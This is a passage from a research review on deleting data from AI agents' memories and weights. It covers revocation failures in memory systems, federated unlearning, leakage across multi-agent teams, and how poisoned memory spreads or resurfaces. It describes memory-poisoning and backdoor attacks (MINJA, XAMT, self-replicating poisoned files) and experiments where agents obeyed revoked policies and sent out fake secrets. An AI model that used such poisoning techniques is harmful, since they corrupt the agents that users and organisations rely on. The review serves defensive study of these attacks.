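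Cleaning only the memory left the whole agent's accuracy on the forget set at 86% and the attack score at 0.621. Unlearning only in the weights left them at 74% and 0.583, so it accounted for most of the effect. The main experiments don't measure how often deleted information flows back, and the only direct evidence that it does is a single case study. Some of the published figures also look wrong, since SBU's results for forgetting 100 questions from MedMCQA, another of the three sets, repeat its results for 1,000.

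### Should a shared record stay?

Wang and colleagues give two incompatible descriptions of what happens to a record with several sources. Their formal rule removes every derived record that the system can reach from a deleted memory:

$$\mathrm{Dep}(D_F) = \{\,v : \text{a chain of links leads from some } m \in D_F \text{ to } v\,\}$$

Suppose the booking agent's weekly summary covers 12 cancellations, including the patient's. Her conversation links to the summary, so the formal rule deletes the summary. The procedure in the previous section would keep the summary and lower its count from 12 to 11.

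Under the formal rule, the hospital loses what the summary recorded about the other eleven patients. If the summary also contained a warning that a stored claim was false, the hospital would lose that too. This is one way a deletion could activate a poisoned memory. Under the procedure, the warning survives, but so do the few words about our patient, because lowering a count doesn't change any text. The paper's guarantee that no derived record remains would then be false. The hospital would need a new summary of the other eleven cases, but neither the rule nor the procedure creates one.

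The procedure only marks reflections, the general conclusions an agent draws from its experience, as outdated. The blocklist covers only the original memories, so the guarantee that blocked items never appear in search results doesn't extend to outdated reflections. The agent can still see them unless retrieval excludes items marked as outdated.

### When a memory system ignores its own marks

Soft revocation keeps an old record but marks it as invalid, which lets an auditor, for example, see which rule applied last year. It protects an agent only if something keeps the old record out of the agent's prompt. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) tested how well retrieval respects these marks in five memory systems that organisations can already use.

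In eight of the nine scenarios, the memory held an old policy that allowed a harmful action and a newer one that forbade it. One old policy let the agent send personal data to outside vendors, and another told it to delete all backups after a suspected breach. In the ninth scenario, the old record was a direct instruction to grant access. The agent received an ordinary question and the records the memory system retrieved, then chose a safe or unsafe action. Nine models, including GPT-5.5, Grok-4 and the open model Gemma-3-27B, ran each scenario ten times, for a total of 810 decisions per memory system.

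The researchers filled the memories in two ways. In direct insertion, they wrote both policies in the system's own format and marked the old one as invalid if the system could store invalid records. In indirect insertion, they supplied ordinary text saying that one policy had replaced the other, and the system had to infer the change from it. The systems failed in three ways.

| What went wrong | Where it happened |
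|---|---|
| The system never recorded that the old policy was invalid | Cognee, LangMem and Mem0, with indirect insertion |
| The system recorded it but didn't tell the application | Zep |
| The system recorded it and showed the mark, but retrieval ignored it | Graphiti by default, and Mem0 with its filter switched off |

With indirect insertion, Zep recorded the change in six of the nine scenarios, Graphiti in four, and Cognee, LangMem and Mem0 in none. The abstract's claim that no system enforces revocation by default is too strong for direct insertion, where Cognee and LangMem deleted the old policy and Mem0 withheld it with a filter that is on by default.

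Graphiti's retrieval ignored the mark. It returned the old policy in every scenario and ranked it above the new one, and agents took the unsafe action in 358 of 810 trials (44%). With Mem0, the rate was 42% with its filter off and 0% with it on. Adding a filter that removed marked records also reduced Graphiti's rate to 0%.

Telling the agent to ignore outdated policies only lowered the average from 43% to 37%. The agent couldn't follow this instruction reliably because it received both policies without dates or marks. Shen and colleagues describe leaving these out as the usual way to build such applications. They didn't test whether including the dates would have been enough.

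The models' unsafe rates ranged from 15% for Grok-4-Fast to 60% for Gemini-2.5-Flash, with no clear relation to their general ability. The scenario mattered more than the model. The agent chose the unsafe action 87% of the time in the three policy scenarios where its instructions contained no relevant safety rule, and 13% of the time in the five where its instructions forbade the action. Most of the unsafe choices in those five came from the scenario about deleting backups. The two groups contained different scenarios, so the gap between them doesn't measure the effect of adding a rule.

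### Why checking the source doesn't help

Several proposed defences against memory poisoning check where a record came from. In one of them, authorised writers sign each record cryptographically, which can expose a note that an outsider planted. But the old policy passes this check because the organisation did write it, and the signature remains genuine after the policy changes. According to Shen and colleagues, these defences don't check whether a record is still valid when the agent reads it.

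Even a filter that removes every revoked record can fail once an agent has acted on one. Shen and colleagues examined runs in which an agent had followed the old policy and stored its decision in Graphiti as a new record. When a second agent then handled a related task, the filter removed the old policy but kept the stored decision, which nobody had marked as invalid. Later agents acted unsafely in 72% to 83% of these runs.

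This was the worst case, because the researchers wrote the decision into the store themselves. When they used Graphiti's normal process instead, it stored only 43 of 358 decisions and marked 21 of those invalid. With the filter on, later agents then acted unsafely in 8% to 13% of runs.

In another test, three agents shared one store. An executor carried out a task and recorded its decision, a reviewer separately judged which action the policy required, and a planner considered the next similar request. The executor acted unsafely in 354 of 810 runs. The reviewer also chose the unsafe action in 341 of those, and all three agents made unsafe choices in 337. When a filter removed revoked records from everything the agents read, none of them made an unsafe choice in any of 810 runs.

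The reviewer never saw the executor's proposal, so it wasn't simply approving the executor's choice. It ran its own query and also retrieved the old policy from the store. When the executor's decision wasn't recorded in the store, the reviewer still agreed with 82% of its unsafe choices, compared with 96% when the decision was recorded. The same model apparently played all three roles in each run, so a reviewer that used a different model or a separate source might have caught more mistakes.

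Shen and colleagues gave agents fake tools, including one for running commands and one for sending data out. In 62 of 360 runs, the old policy led the agent to use a dangerous tool, and in 9 the agent sent out a fake secret. A guardrail that blocked dangerous commands made little difference, with counts of 62 and 7, because the old policy also permitted actions that the guardrail didn't recognise as dangerous. Filtering the memory reduced the counts to 8 and 0.

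### A guard between the memory and the agent

Filtering out revoked records by their marks works only if the application can see those marks. Shen and colleagues therefore built a guard that checks retrieved records before they reach the agent and requires no change to the memory system. The guard first withholds any record visibly marked as revoked, then compares the rest in pairs and withholds the older of any two that conflict.

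The guard treats two records as conflicting if they seem to disagree and the number of words they share is at least 45% of the number in the shorter record, ignoring common words. Signs of disagreement are opposite terms, different numbers, or a "not" that appears in only one record. If the guard can't determine which record is older, it keeps both and reports the conflict. An earlier version treated the lower-ranked record as the older one. On a memory system that supplied no dates, that version withheld the current policy and kept the old one, which raised the unsafe rate from 0% to 100%.

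Where marks were visible, the guard withheld all 30 revoked records that the systems returned and no current ones. Its second step made a difference with Mem0 and indirect insertion. In that setting, agents acted unsafely 5 or 24 times in 810 with the ordinary filter, depending on the configuration, and never with the guard.

The guard did little for Zep, where unsafe actions fell only from 364 to 315. Zep splits one policy into several facts and revokes only some of them, and the guard caught 4 of the 14 revoked facts. The guard also makes mistakes when it compares words. In the worst case, it withheld 6 of 15 current facts. With Cognee and indirect insertion, unsafe actions rose from 44 without the guard to 53 with it.

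The rule of favoring the newer record could also help an attacker. If an attacker adds a false note that contradicts an older, correct one, the guard might withhold the correct one. The same could happen with an agent's own unsafe decision, since its record would be newer than the current policy. Shen and colleagues didn't test the guard in either case.

### Deleting exactly by construction

Text removed from a model's working context can also leave traces behind. As a language model processes a prompt, it saves intermediate results for each token. In an ordinary transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, those results depend on all the text before that token. If the prompt contains a patient's record followed by a scheduling guide, the saved results for the guide partly depend on the record. To remove the record completely, the system has to recompute the results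 for everything after it.

Wang and Liu (2026), in *Memory as a Cache*, present a different design called SMem. It divides the text into blocks of 64 tokens and encodes each one without looking at the others. The model combines information from different blocks only when it generates text, and doing so never changes what is stored for them. The memory is therefore just a collection of separate parts:

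$$m = \mu_1 \uplus \mu_2 \uplus \dots \uplus \mu_B$$

Here $\mu_j$ is what the model stored for block $j$, and $\uplus$ means combining the parts without mixing them. Since no other part contains anything from block $j$, deleting $\mu_j$ leaves exactly the memory that would exist if the model had never read that block. This is true for any model weights, however well training went.

Wang and Liu checked this by hiding a short key and a value in a long text and asking models for the value. Before deletion, the models found the value between 3% and 82% of the time, depending on the setting. After the block containing it was deleted, they found it at most 0.3% of the time in all 40 settings, the same as if it had never been there.

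SMem can't be added to an existing model, so developers who want this exactness would have to train a new one from scratch. The largest SMem model in the experiments had 1.4 billion weights. SMem predicted text about as well as a comparable transformer, with an error measure between 4.7% lower and 2.8% higher. But a transformer with rotary position encoding, which most current models use, did 7% to 8% better than SMem.

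Deleting a block also leaves whatever the model can do without it. In one experiment, small models correctly reproduced about 60% of rare words that had appeared earlier in a text, and still reproduced 36% after every earlier block containing the evidence was deleted. About half of this remaining accuracy came from the memory of the block they were working on, and the other half came from the weights and the words in that block. Wang and Liu say that deletion from memory "says nothing about the weights".

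SMem also deletes data by block, so a fact can survive in another block. If an agent had summarized the patient's record, the summary would be in a separate block and would remain after the record was deleted. A hospital using SMem would still need something like SBU's dependency graph to find that summary, and some form of unlearning to remove anything that fine-tuning had put into the weights.

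## What happens to a deletion once agents have shared what they know?

A deletion that works at first can fail later if agents keep learning from one another. A model that learned from the deleted data may already have produced new training data containing the same behaviour. Agents that answer questions as a team may also reveal a deleted fact in pieces. The main experiments on these two problems measure privacy and whether ordinary behaviour persists, and none includes an attacker who plants a backdoor. Other researchers have studied how poison spreads between agents, but mostly without any deletion.

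### How deleted behaviour returns through new data

*When Unlearning Fails* examines robots that learn as a federation. Each robot attempts tasks with the current shared model, and software checks whether each attempt succeeded. The robot adds recordings of its successes to its own training data for the next round of federated training. The model therefore influences the data it will later learn from.

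Suppose a factory contributes recordings of a robot arm that always approaches a bowl from the left, and the shared model picks up the habit. Robots in other factories then use the model, approach bowls from the left and record their successes. If the first factory withdraws its recordings, the federation could retrain from scratch without them, but the training data would still include the other robots' recordings, which contain the same habit. The paper calls this an influence echo.

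The forget set's influence on later data also complicates the definition of exact unlearning. Without the forget set, the robots would have run a different model and recorded different movements, so the retain set would also have been different. To find out what would have happened, the federation would have to collect all its later data again, which a live network can't do.

### Tracing the echo with a ledger

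The paper proposes a method called MUTE, which begins by estimating how far the influence has spread. During normal operation, the server keeps a ledger of the model version the robots used in each round, the clients that took part and the weight each one had. When a deletion request arrives, the server replays the ledger. It gives an influence of 1 to the model at the round where the forget set entered training, and calculates the influence of each later version as

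$$\gamma[t+1] = (1-\beta[t])\,\gamma[t] + \beta[t]\sum_k \tilde{w}_k[t]\,\gamma_k^{d}[t]$$

Here $\gamma[t]$ is the influence on version $t$, $\beta[t]$ is the relative size of that round's update, $\tilde{w}_k[t]$ is client $k$'s share of the data, and $\gamma_k^{d}[t]$ is the average influence score of client $k$'s recordings. A recording made with version $t$ gets the score $\eta\,\gamma[t]$. The shaping factor $\eta$, set to 0.6 in the experiments, represents how strongly a model affects the data robots collect with it.

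In an invented example, the robots have 40 old recordings that the forget set never influenced. They make 20 new recordings with each model version, and $\beta$ is always 0.5. To keep the arithmetic short, the example leaves out the forget set. The 20 recordings made with the first version score 0.6 × 1, or 0.60. The average over all 60 recordings is 0.20, so the second version has an influence of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.20, or 0.60. Recordings made with the second version score 0.6 × 0.60, or 0.36.

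The deletion request arrives after the robots have used four versions. MUTE quarantines recordings that score 0.15 or more, which removes them from training. Recordings that score between 0.05 and 0.15 count for slightly less in training, and those below 0.05 count as usual.

| Model version | Influence without quarantine | Score of new recordings | Influence with quarantine | Score of new recordings |
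|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.42 | 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.25 |
| 4, followed by the request | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| 6 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| 7 | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.04 |

All 80 recordings made since the forget set arrived score at least 0.15, so the fifth version trains only on the 40 old ones. By the seventh version, new recordings score below 0.05 and training can use them normally. Without quarantine, the influence falls only from 0.33 to 0.24 over the same three rounds, because training on the affected recordings keeps reintroducing it into the model.

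The server sends out one influence number per model version, and each client scores its own recordings and returns only their average.

### Erasure, quarantine and audit

The client that holds the forget set, the data to be deleted, trains the model with negative preference optimization to erase that data's direct influence. A second loss term preserves the model's behaviour on retained data. The training changes only an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to a fixed model, so the uploads are small.

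Later training could easily undo the erasure, because the retained recordings resemble the deleted ones. MUTE therefore removes part of every later update:

$$\Delta\theta_k \leftarrow (I - VV^{\top})\,\Delta\theta_k$$

The columns of $V$ are the main directions in which forgetting changes the weights. If a model had only two weights and forgetting affected only the first, an update of (3, 4) would become (0, 4).

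Quarantined recordings stay on the client's device, and the paper says a recording returns to training once its score falls below the threshold. But a recording's score depends on the model version that produced it, and it is unclear from the ledger's formula how that score would fall.

The audit uses two tests. One is a membership inference attack on the forget set, for which the ideal score is 0.5. The other is the influence regeneration rate, which compares how often the model shows the deleted behaviour before and after the request:

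$$\text{IRR} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{t=1}^{K} \frac{\text{FSR after } t \text{ rounds}}{\text{FSR before the request}}$$

The forget success rate (FSR) is how often the model reproduces the deleted behaviour. If the FSR was 80% before the deletion request, 20% after one round and 40% after two, the regeneration rate over those two rounds would be the average of 20/80 and 40/80, or 0.375.

If a test fails, the server schedules more erasure or quarantine within limits on time and communication. It picks a schedule that it predicts will shrink the remaining influence over time. Once both tests pass, the clients return to normal training with periodic audits.

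### The robot experiment

The researchers tested MUTE on ten robot-arm tasks from the LIBERO benchmark, divided unevenly among five clients. They used two models, MiniVLA with one billion weights and π0 with three billion, which turn camera images and written instructions into arm movements. Training ran for five rounds before the deletion request and eight rounds after it. Each request covered selected recordings, all recordings from one client, or all recordings for one task.

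The table shows regeneration rates. The last column is for a reference system that never trained on the forget set or on anything robots recorded under that set's influence.

| Model and request | Full retraining | Best of five earlier methods | MUTE | Reference system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniVLA, selected recordings | 0.931 | 0.844 | 0.317 | 0.623 |
| MiniVLA, one client | 0.802 | 0.702 | 0.118 | 0.160 |
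| MiniVLA, one task | 1.000 | 0.967 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| π0, selected recordings | 0.645 | 0.466 | 0.401 | 0.443 |
| π0, one client | 0.619 | 0.550 | 0.150 | 0.177 |
| π0, one task | 0.810 | 0.587 | 0.068 | 0.105 |

After the federation deleted a task and retrained MiniVLA, the model performed that task as often as before, presumably because the robots' own later recordings of the task had remained in the retain set. A further test supports this explanation: keeping only 20% of the affected recordings raised the regeneration rate after retraining to 0.989, while the reference system stayed at zero from the same starting point.

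The result for selected recordings on MiniVLA is harder to interpret. The reference system was trained without those recordings, yet it showed the deleted behaviour 62% as often as the original model did. It probably learned the behaviour from other recordings of the same tasks. *Rethinking Federated Unlearning via the Lens of Memorization* (2026) describes a similar overlap between clients' data, which can preserve information from a deleted client even after retraining. The paper argues that a federation shouldn't erase information that the remaining clients also provide.

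By that standard, the right target for this request is 0.623, although the MUTE researchers treat zero as ideal. Retraining's result of 0.931 was 0.308 too high, and MUTE's result of 0.317 was 0.306 too low. Retraining therefore removed too little and MUTE too much, by almost the same amount, so this headline comparison doesn't show that MUTE deleted the recordings more accurately. The results for clients and tasks are much better evidence for MUTE, because it was close to the reference there and retraining was far from it.

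The membership test has a similar problem. For the same request, MUTE scored 0.659 and the reference system scored 0.322, although the ideal score was meant to be 0.5. A score below 0.5 means the model made larger errors on the forget set than on the comparison data, perhaps because the forget set was harder.

### Does the ledger find the affected data?

The ledger was poor at identifying which recordings the forget set had influenced. In one test, its scores ranked affected recordings above unaffected ones only 51% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A score calculated separately for each recording achieved 80%. The researchers explain that MUTE still works because it quarantines almost every recording made after the forget set entered training.

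Without quarantine, MiniVLA's regeneration rates rose to between 0.67 and 0.78. But a federation might do about as well without a ledger if it excluded everything its robots had recorded since the deleted data arrived. That would be acceptable after five rounds, but after a year it might mean discarding nearly everything the robots had learned on the job.

MUTE also made the robots less capable in some tests. After MUTE made MiniVLA forget one client, the model succeeded at 40.5% of attempts on the remaining tasks, compared with 56.2% after retraining and 49.3% for the reference system. But MUTE was faster than retraining in a test with real robot arms, responding to requests in 116 to 201 seconds rather than 245 to 557.

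The experiments had no attacker, so they don't show whether a backdoor would produce an echo, and the two possibilities that follow are speculation. A backdoor might produce a weaker echo, because a robot would record the hidden behaviour only if the trigger appeared during its work and the attempt still counted as a success. An echo could also be protective if traces of deleted camouflage samples survived in later data and kept a backdoor like BadFU's partly suppressed.

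### When a team reveals what its members have forgotten

Agents can also undo a deletion without further training, because their separate answers may reveal more together than each does alone. *Does Unlearning Survive Collaboration?* (Liu, Teng and colleagues, 2026) studied teams in which three copies of a language model answer a question separately and a fourth copy, the aggregator, combines their answers. All four copies use the same weights, which have already been through unlearning.

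In one example, the model refused to give a person's email address when asked directly. When copies of the model worked as a team, they revealed the person's identity, the format of the address and the domain name, which was enough to work out the address.

Collaboration also weakened forgetting more generally. With a Llama model and the SimNPO unlearning method, a single copy's answers contained 16.2% of the words in the deleted answers, counting only words in the same order, while the team's final answers contained 28.6%.

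Testing only the final answer can miss some of this leakage. One copy might state the deleted fact in a message, and the aggregator might then refuse to repeat it in the final answer. Anyone who could read the messages would still learn the fact.

Even checking every message separately isn't enough, as Liu, Teng and colleagues prove with a simple construction. Suppose the deleted fact is a date of birth that could fall in any of 50 years, and for simplicity every month has 30 days. One agent reveals the year, another the month and a third the day.

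- Someone who sees only the year has 360 possible dates left, so their chance of guessing the right one is 1 in 360.
- Someone who sees only the month has 1,500 dates left.
- Someone who sees only the day has 600 left.
- Someone who sees all three messages knows the date.

If three people each saw one message and guessed, the chance that any of them was right would be at most about 0.5%. With all three messages, the chance is 100%. In the general version, the fact has $N$ independent parts, each with $q$ equally likely values, and each message reveals one part. The best possible chances of recovering the whole fact are then

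$$P(\text{from one message}) = q^{-(N-1)}, \qquad P(\text{from all messages}) = 1$$

As the number of possible values per part grows, the chance of recovering the complete fact from one message approaches zero, while the chance of recovering it from all the messages remains 1. The proof covers only recovery of the complete fact, so a single message can still reveal something private, such as the year of birth. It also shows only that this kind of leak is possible, and experiments are needed to measure how often it happens.

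### Training a model against its own team's leaks

The proposed remedy is Aggregation-Conditioned Unlearning (ACU). During training, the team answers questions about the data it should forget, and a separate language model called the reader tries to reconstruct the deleted answers. The reader is given the questions and the team's messages but not the correct answers. It tries with each message alone, with all three together, and with the full trajectory (the three messages plus the final answer). ACU also scores the final answer and a single copy's direct answer without the reader, making seven checks.

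The training objective is

$$\min_\theta \; \max_a R(\theta, a) + \lambda L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

where $R(\theta,a)$ is the average share of the deleted answers that check $a$ recovers, $L_{\text{retain}}$ is the model's error on data it should keep, and $\lambda$ sets how much that error counts. Because of the maximum, a model can't make up for a serious leak in one check by doing well in the others. The method also limits how much the quality of its other answers may fall, both for one copy and for the team.

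ACU tests which message caused a leak by replacing one message at a time and regenerating the rest of the conversation. If the reader recovers 60% of the answer with the original message and an average of 20% with the replacements, training makes the original message less likely.

Training on final answers alone would provide no such signal. Suppose each of the three agents independently reveals its part of the date half the time, but the aggregator always refuses to answer. Someone who reads the messages gets all three parts 12.5% of the time, yet the final answers look perfect. If training reduces each agent's rate to 30%, the chance of getting all three parts falls to 2.7%.

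### How well it worked

Liu, Teng and colleagues tested ACU on TOFU, a benchmark of 200 invented authors, by making a Llama model forget 20 of them. They mainly compared ACU with a version trained only on direct and final answers. In the table, "full trajectory" is the share of the deleted answer's words that the reader recovered in the right order, and "facts" is the share of individual facts it recovered.

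| Training method | Final answer | Full trajectory | Facts | Refusals of harmless questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct and final answers only | 11.9% | 41.8% | 34.2% | 25.4% |
| Also penalises leaks in raw messages | 12.9% | 28.7% | 25.6% | 8.6% |
| ACU | 12.5% | 19.3% | 18.7% | 5.2% |

The final answers look almost equally safe in all three cases, but the messages that led to them differ considerably. ACU cut recovery from the full trajectory by more than half, while the quality of answers about other authors stayed about the same. It also lowered recovery from 49.4% to 25.0% with seven agents instead of three, and from 45.0% to 21.4% with a reader that was not used in training.

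Complementary clues like those in the date example explain only a small part of the leakage. In 14 of 200 cases with the answer-only version, the reader recovered a complete answer from the three messages together but not from any one alone. With ACU, this happened in 3 cases. When the researchers inspected the 14 cases, they found complementary clues in 10. In three others, the reader had missed a complete answer in a single message, and the last case was unclear. Removing the key clues from the 10 cases left one complete recovery, while removing the same amount of irrelevant text left nine. The effect in the proof does occur, but single messages leaked much more. An evaluator who picked the most revealing message for each question would have recovered 34.6% of the deleted answers' words, compared with 42.1% from all three messages.

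A model retrained without the forgotten authors scored 21.4%, slightly worse than ACU. As in the robot experiment, a system that never had the data doesn't score zero, because it may produce plausible guesses that share words, and sometimes facts, with the right answer.

The comparison with retraining also depends on how many tokens the reader can write. The earlier figures used a limit of 96. With a limit of 64, recovery was 14.3% for ACU and 9.8% for the retrained model. The lower limit reduced the share of facts recovered from 19.0% to 3.6% for the retrained model, but only from 18.7% to 15.1% for ACU. The longer answers may have given the retrained model's guesses more chances to be right, while ACU may have left some real knowledge behind. A membership inference attack was consistent with this, scoring 0.56 for ACU and 0.48 for the retrained model.

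These experiments test privacy in teams that share one model, and they include no attacker, poison or backdoor. ACU would be difficult to apply to agents with different owners, because its reader must have access to every message and its training updates a model that all the agents share.

*Seven Security Challenges That Must be Solved in Cross-domain Multi-agent LLM Systems* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how such leaks could occur between organisations. An outside contractor asks a company's payroll agent for the highest salary in a department, then asks its personnel agent who earns the most there. Each answer may comply with company policy, but together they reveal one person's salary. Ko and colleagues suggest a firewall that reads the whole conversation across agents, but note that organisations often can't share all their logs. This is a position paper and reports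 no experiments.

### Poisoning a memory that many agents use

A shared store lets one harmful record reach many agents. Sharma, Arafat and colleagues (2025), in *Bilevel Optimization for Covert Memory Tampering in Heterogeneous Multi-Agent Architectures (XAMT)*, describe an attacker who looks for the smallest change to a shared memory that would cause the most damage. They express this as two nested problems:

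$$\min_\delta \; L_A(\theta^*(\delta)) + \lambda R(\delta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \theta^*(\delta) \in \arg\min_\theta L_S(\theta, M+\delta)$$

The shared memory is $M$ and the attacker's change to it is $\delta$. In the inner problem, on the right, the agents train as usual on the altered memory, which gives them the parameters $\theta^*(\delta)$. In the outer problem, the attacker chooses $\delta$ while anticipating that training. $L_A$ is low when the agents behave as the attacker wants, and $R(\delta)$ penalizes changes that are easy to notice. The penalty depends on the size of the change for numerical data, and for text it depends on how far the meaning moves from the original and how much text the attacker adds.

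The same formula covers two kinds of shared memory. One is a replay buffer, where agents that learn by trial and error pool their experience for training. The other is a knowledge base that language-model agents search. The attacker can write to the memory and knows how the victims learn. The victims have only simple checks for unusual entries.

The paper's numbers for XAMT are targets that no experiment has confirmed: a 40% loss of performance after altering at most 1% of a replay buffer, and a 90% attack success rate after poisoning at most 0.1% of a knowledge base. The captions describe what the plots are "expected to show". XAMT is therefore useful as a precise description of a threat, but the paper provides no evidence that the attack works. The attack also has no deletion step.

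### From one agent to many

*MEMSAD* (2026) simulated poison spreading among 20 agents, much as a disease does. The simulation started with five poisoned entries and assumed a 30% chance of poisoned content being stored again. The poison reached 90% of the agents by step 14, with or without a detector. The detector quarantined about five entries per run and reduced the number of new poisoned entries by 22%, but the initial entries it missed were enough to spread the poison. Because the 30% figure was an assumption, the simulation can't predict how fast poison would spread among real agents.

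Larger simulations show broadly similar results. In their survey, Lin and colleagues describe an attack that spread through up to one million simulated agents as they chatted in random pairs, as well as prompts that copy themselves from one email assistant to another. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) explains that harmful content can spread through a shared store faster than each agent's own checks can contain it, because every agent trusts the store.

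Giving every agent a private memory doesn't fully prevent this. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) studies assistants with separate owners and memories, whose users exchange files. A poisoned file gets harmful content into one assistant's memory, and the assistant may later write that content into another document. When its user sends that document to a colleague, the colleague's assistant reads it and may store the content too. The content can spread this way through ordinary file sharing, even though the assistants never communicate directly.

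Content can also change form as agents share it. *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents* (2026) compared 200 pairs of multi-agent conversations to trace the effect of toxic messages. In one representative example, an agent condensed a toxic message into a summary that a toxicity classifier rated as acceptable, but a later agent that read the summary still gave a hostile reply. The paper calls this memory laundering. If an operator then deleted the original message, the harmful influence would remain in the summary, which would pass a standard filter.

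Contamination can also happen without an attacker. Hu and colleagues tested a version of cross-user memory in which every agent could see all users' preferences. The system labelled each preference with its owner and told the agent that the current user's preferences took priority. Agents still sometimes applied the wrong person's preferences, including coding conventions that broke the current user's rules. Deleting a user's preferences from the store wouldn't correct work that other people's agents had already done using them.

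### What spreading means for deletion

A deletion also has to reach any copies that agents have made. In MemoryDojo, Yang and colleagues found such copies in all five memory systems, but agents in later tasks retrieved them with the original more often than alone. This suggests that deleting the original would remove at least part of the poison from many of those tasks. But MemoryDojo tested agents one at a time, and an operator who controls one agent's memory may have no access to other agents' memories.

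Small failure rates add up across many stores. Suppose 20 agents each have a copy of a poisoned entry, and a cleaning method has a 95% chance of removing each copy. If the attempts are independent, the chance of removing all 20 is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. In the other 64% of cases, at least one copy would remain and could spread again.

An operator also needs to know whether the poison is gone or just inactive. *MAPLE-Guard* (2026) separately measures a persistence rate, the share of stored poison that is still active after a dormant period, and a use rate, the share of retrieved poison that enters an agent's prompt. A good filter can bring the use rate close to zero while every poisoned entry remains in the store. Filtering protected all three agents in the shared-store revocation test, but that protection lasts only as long as every agent reads through the filter.

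Finding the copies is hardest when agents belong to different organisations. MUTE's ledger depends on a single server that tracks which model version every client used. Ko and colleagues point out that separate organisations keep separate logs with different retention rules, so no single party may be able to trace a record from its source to the decisions it influenced. A hospital that discovers a poisoned entry could delete it and everything its own agents made from it, but couldn't check what other hospitals' agents had copied.

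## Could deleting a memory switch on a poisoned one, and who could make it happen?

Deleting a memory could probably switch on a poisoned one, but nobody seems to have demonstrated it. A dozen differently worded searches of preprints and the web on 4 December 2026 found no experiment in which deleting a harmless memory activated a poisoned one, in a single agent or in a group.

Researchers have mostly treated deletion as a remedy for poisoned memory. *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026) presents a method that probes an agent's memory to expose poisoned entries, so that the agent can forget those and keep the rest. The survey by Lin and colleagues has a section on forgetting and rollback, but that section covers failed recovery and poison that survives deletion. According to Promptfoo, which makes tools for testing AI systems, a study of "sleeper" memory poisoning lists deletion and correction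 among the things it didn't evaluate systematically.

The closest experiment is in *EvolvAttack* (2026). Its agent runs on a model that reads images and text and contains an attacker's backdoor, whose effect depends on what is in the agent's memory. The researchers tried to suppress the attack by adding clean entries to the memory. A single batch had no lasting effect because newer interactions soon displaced it, and the attack eventually succeeded 100% of the time. The harmful behaviour thus returned after harmless records were lost through ordinary turnover, without any deletion request. The backdoored model also kept writing new attack content, so the loss of the clean entries may not have been the only cause.

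Five routes to activation seem possible, and the evidence for them differs. A route is demonstrated if someone has deleted the suppressor and measured the resulting harm. It is partly supported if experiments have changed the same thing by means other than deletion and measured the agent's behaviour. It is inferred if it follows from how these systems work but nobody has measured the effect on behaviour.

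### A poisoned record moves up the list (partly supported)

Suppose a shop's support agent retrieves the three stored records that best match each question. A customer asks for a refund on a kettle bought 40 days ago, and four records are relevant.

| Record | Similarity to the question |
|---|---|
| The refund rule: a manager must approve refunds after 30 days | 0.91 |
| A conversation with another customer, Ms Ortiz, about a late refund | 0.88 |
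| A note on how to return small appliances | 0.86 |
| A poisoned note: late refunds no longer need approval | 0.80 |

The agent sees the first three and asks a manager. Then Ms Ortiz asks the shop to delete her conversation, and the shop deletes it completely. The next time someone asks about a late refund, the poisoned note moves into the third slot, although nobody has edited it and its score is still 0.80.

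The agent now has the real rule and a false note that contradicts it, and it may still follow the rule. If the shop had deleted the rule instead, the agent would have nothing to contradict the note, unless Ms Ortiz's conversation mentioned the manager's approval.

More generally, suppose $r$ harmless records score above the poison and the agent retrieves $k$ records. The poison stays out as long as $r$ is at least $k$. If a deletion removes $d$ of the records above it, the poison gets in when

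$$r - d < k$$

In the example, $r$ and $k$ are both 3, so one deletion is enough. With ten harmless records above the poison, it would take eight. One customer's request would rarely remove eight records on the same subject, but a company's withdrawal from a consortium might easily do so. Some systems also require a minimum score, and if it were 0.85, the third slot would stay empty.

The best evidence for this route comes from *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (Sunil, Sinha and colleagues, 2026), which tested the MINJA attack on an agent that looks up health records for hospital staff. All users share one memory, the agent retrieves up to three earlier queries, and the attack makes it return another patient's data. With GPT-4o-mini and no other records in memory, the attack succeeded about 62% of the time. When the memory already contained six correct queries,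 two of them about the same patient, the success rate was 6.67%. The injection success rate also fell, from 100% to 26.67%, because correct records took retrieval slots that poisoned ones would otherwise have filled.

Sunil and colleagues didn't then delete the correct records, but their comparison is still some evidence about deletion. Plain retrieval depends only on what is in the store now, so a store that has lost six records returns the same results as one that never had them. However, in MINJA the agent itself writes the poisoned records. With an empty memory, it had no correct examples to imitate, so the poison may have differed between the two conditions, whereas a deletion would leave the poison unchanged. The sample size is also unclear, since the paper describes 50 attack prompts and 6.67% isn't a possible share of 50.

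Harmless records give much less protection against carefully optimised poison. When Zang and colleagues increased the number of harmless entries from 100 to 3,000, the share of cases with poison among the top five results fell from 99% to 77% in the worst-affected setting. The agent still did what the attacker wanted 59% to 69% of the time. Such poison mostly reaches the top results without any deletion. The refund example involves weaker poison that ranks just outside the results, perhaps because the attacker wrote it for a slightly different question.

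The number of records an agent retrieves also matters. Zang and colleagues' attack succeeded 34% to 39% of the time when the agent retrieved one record and 67% to 73% when it retrieved five. An agent that retrieves fewer records is safer before any deletion, but more of the poison in its store may then rank just below the cutoff, where a deletion could move it into the results.

### A correction disappears (partly supported)

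A deletion could also remove a record that contradicts the poison, while the agent still retrieves the poison. Memory stores often contain both sides of a contradiction. *StaleBench* (2026), a test of outdated information in agent memory, examined a release of a memory system that doesn't reconcile new statements with old ones. The system had turned 329 statements into 857 memories, and 94.7% of the time it gave the model both a current value and an outdated one. If a user deleted only the current value, the agent would be left with the outdated one.

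In Sunil and colleagues' tests with a Llama model, correct records seem to have overridden the poison without displacing it. The injection rate stayed at 99.95%, but the attack success rate fell from 52.94% to 0%. Sunil and colleagues suggest that the model followed the pattern of the correct examples. *The Envelope Layer* (Han, 2026) found a similar effect with records of past attempts. Remembering a success made agents more likely to go along with a malicious request, but in most combinations they returned to their no-memory behaviour when the memory also held a conflicting record.

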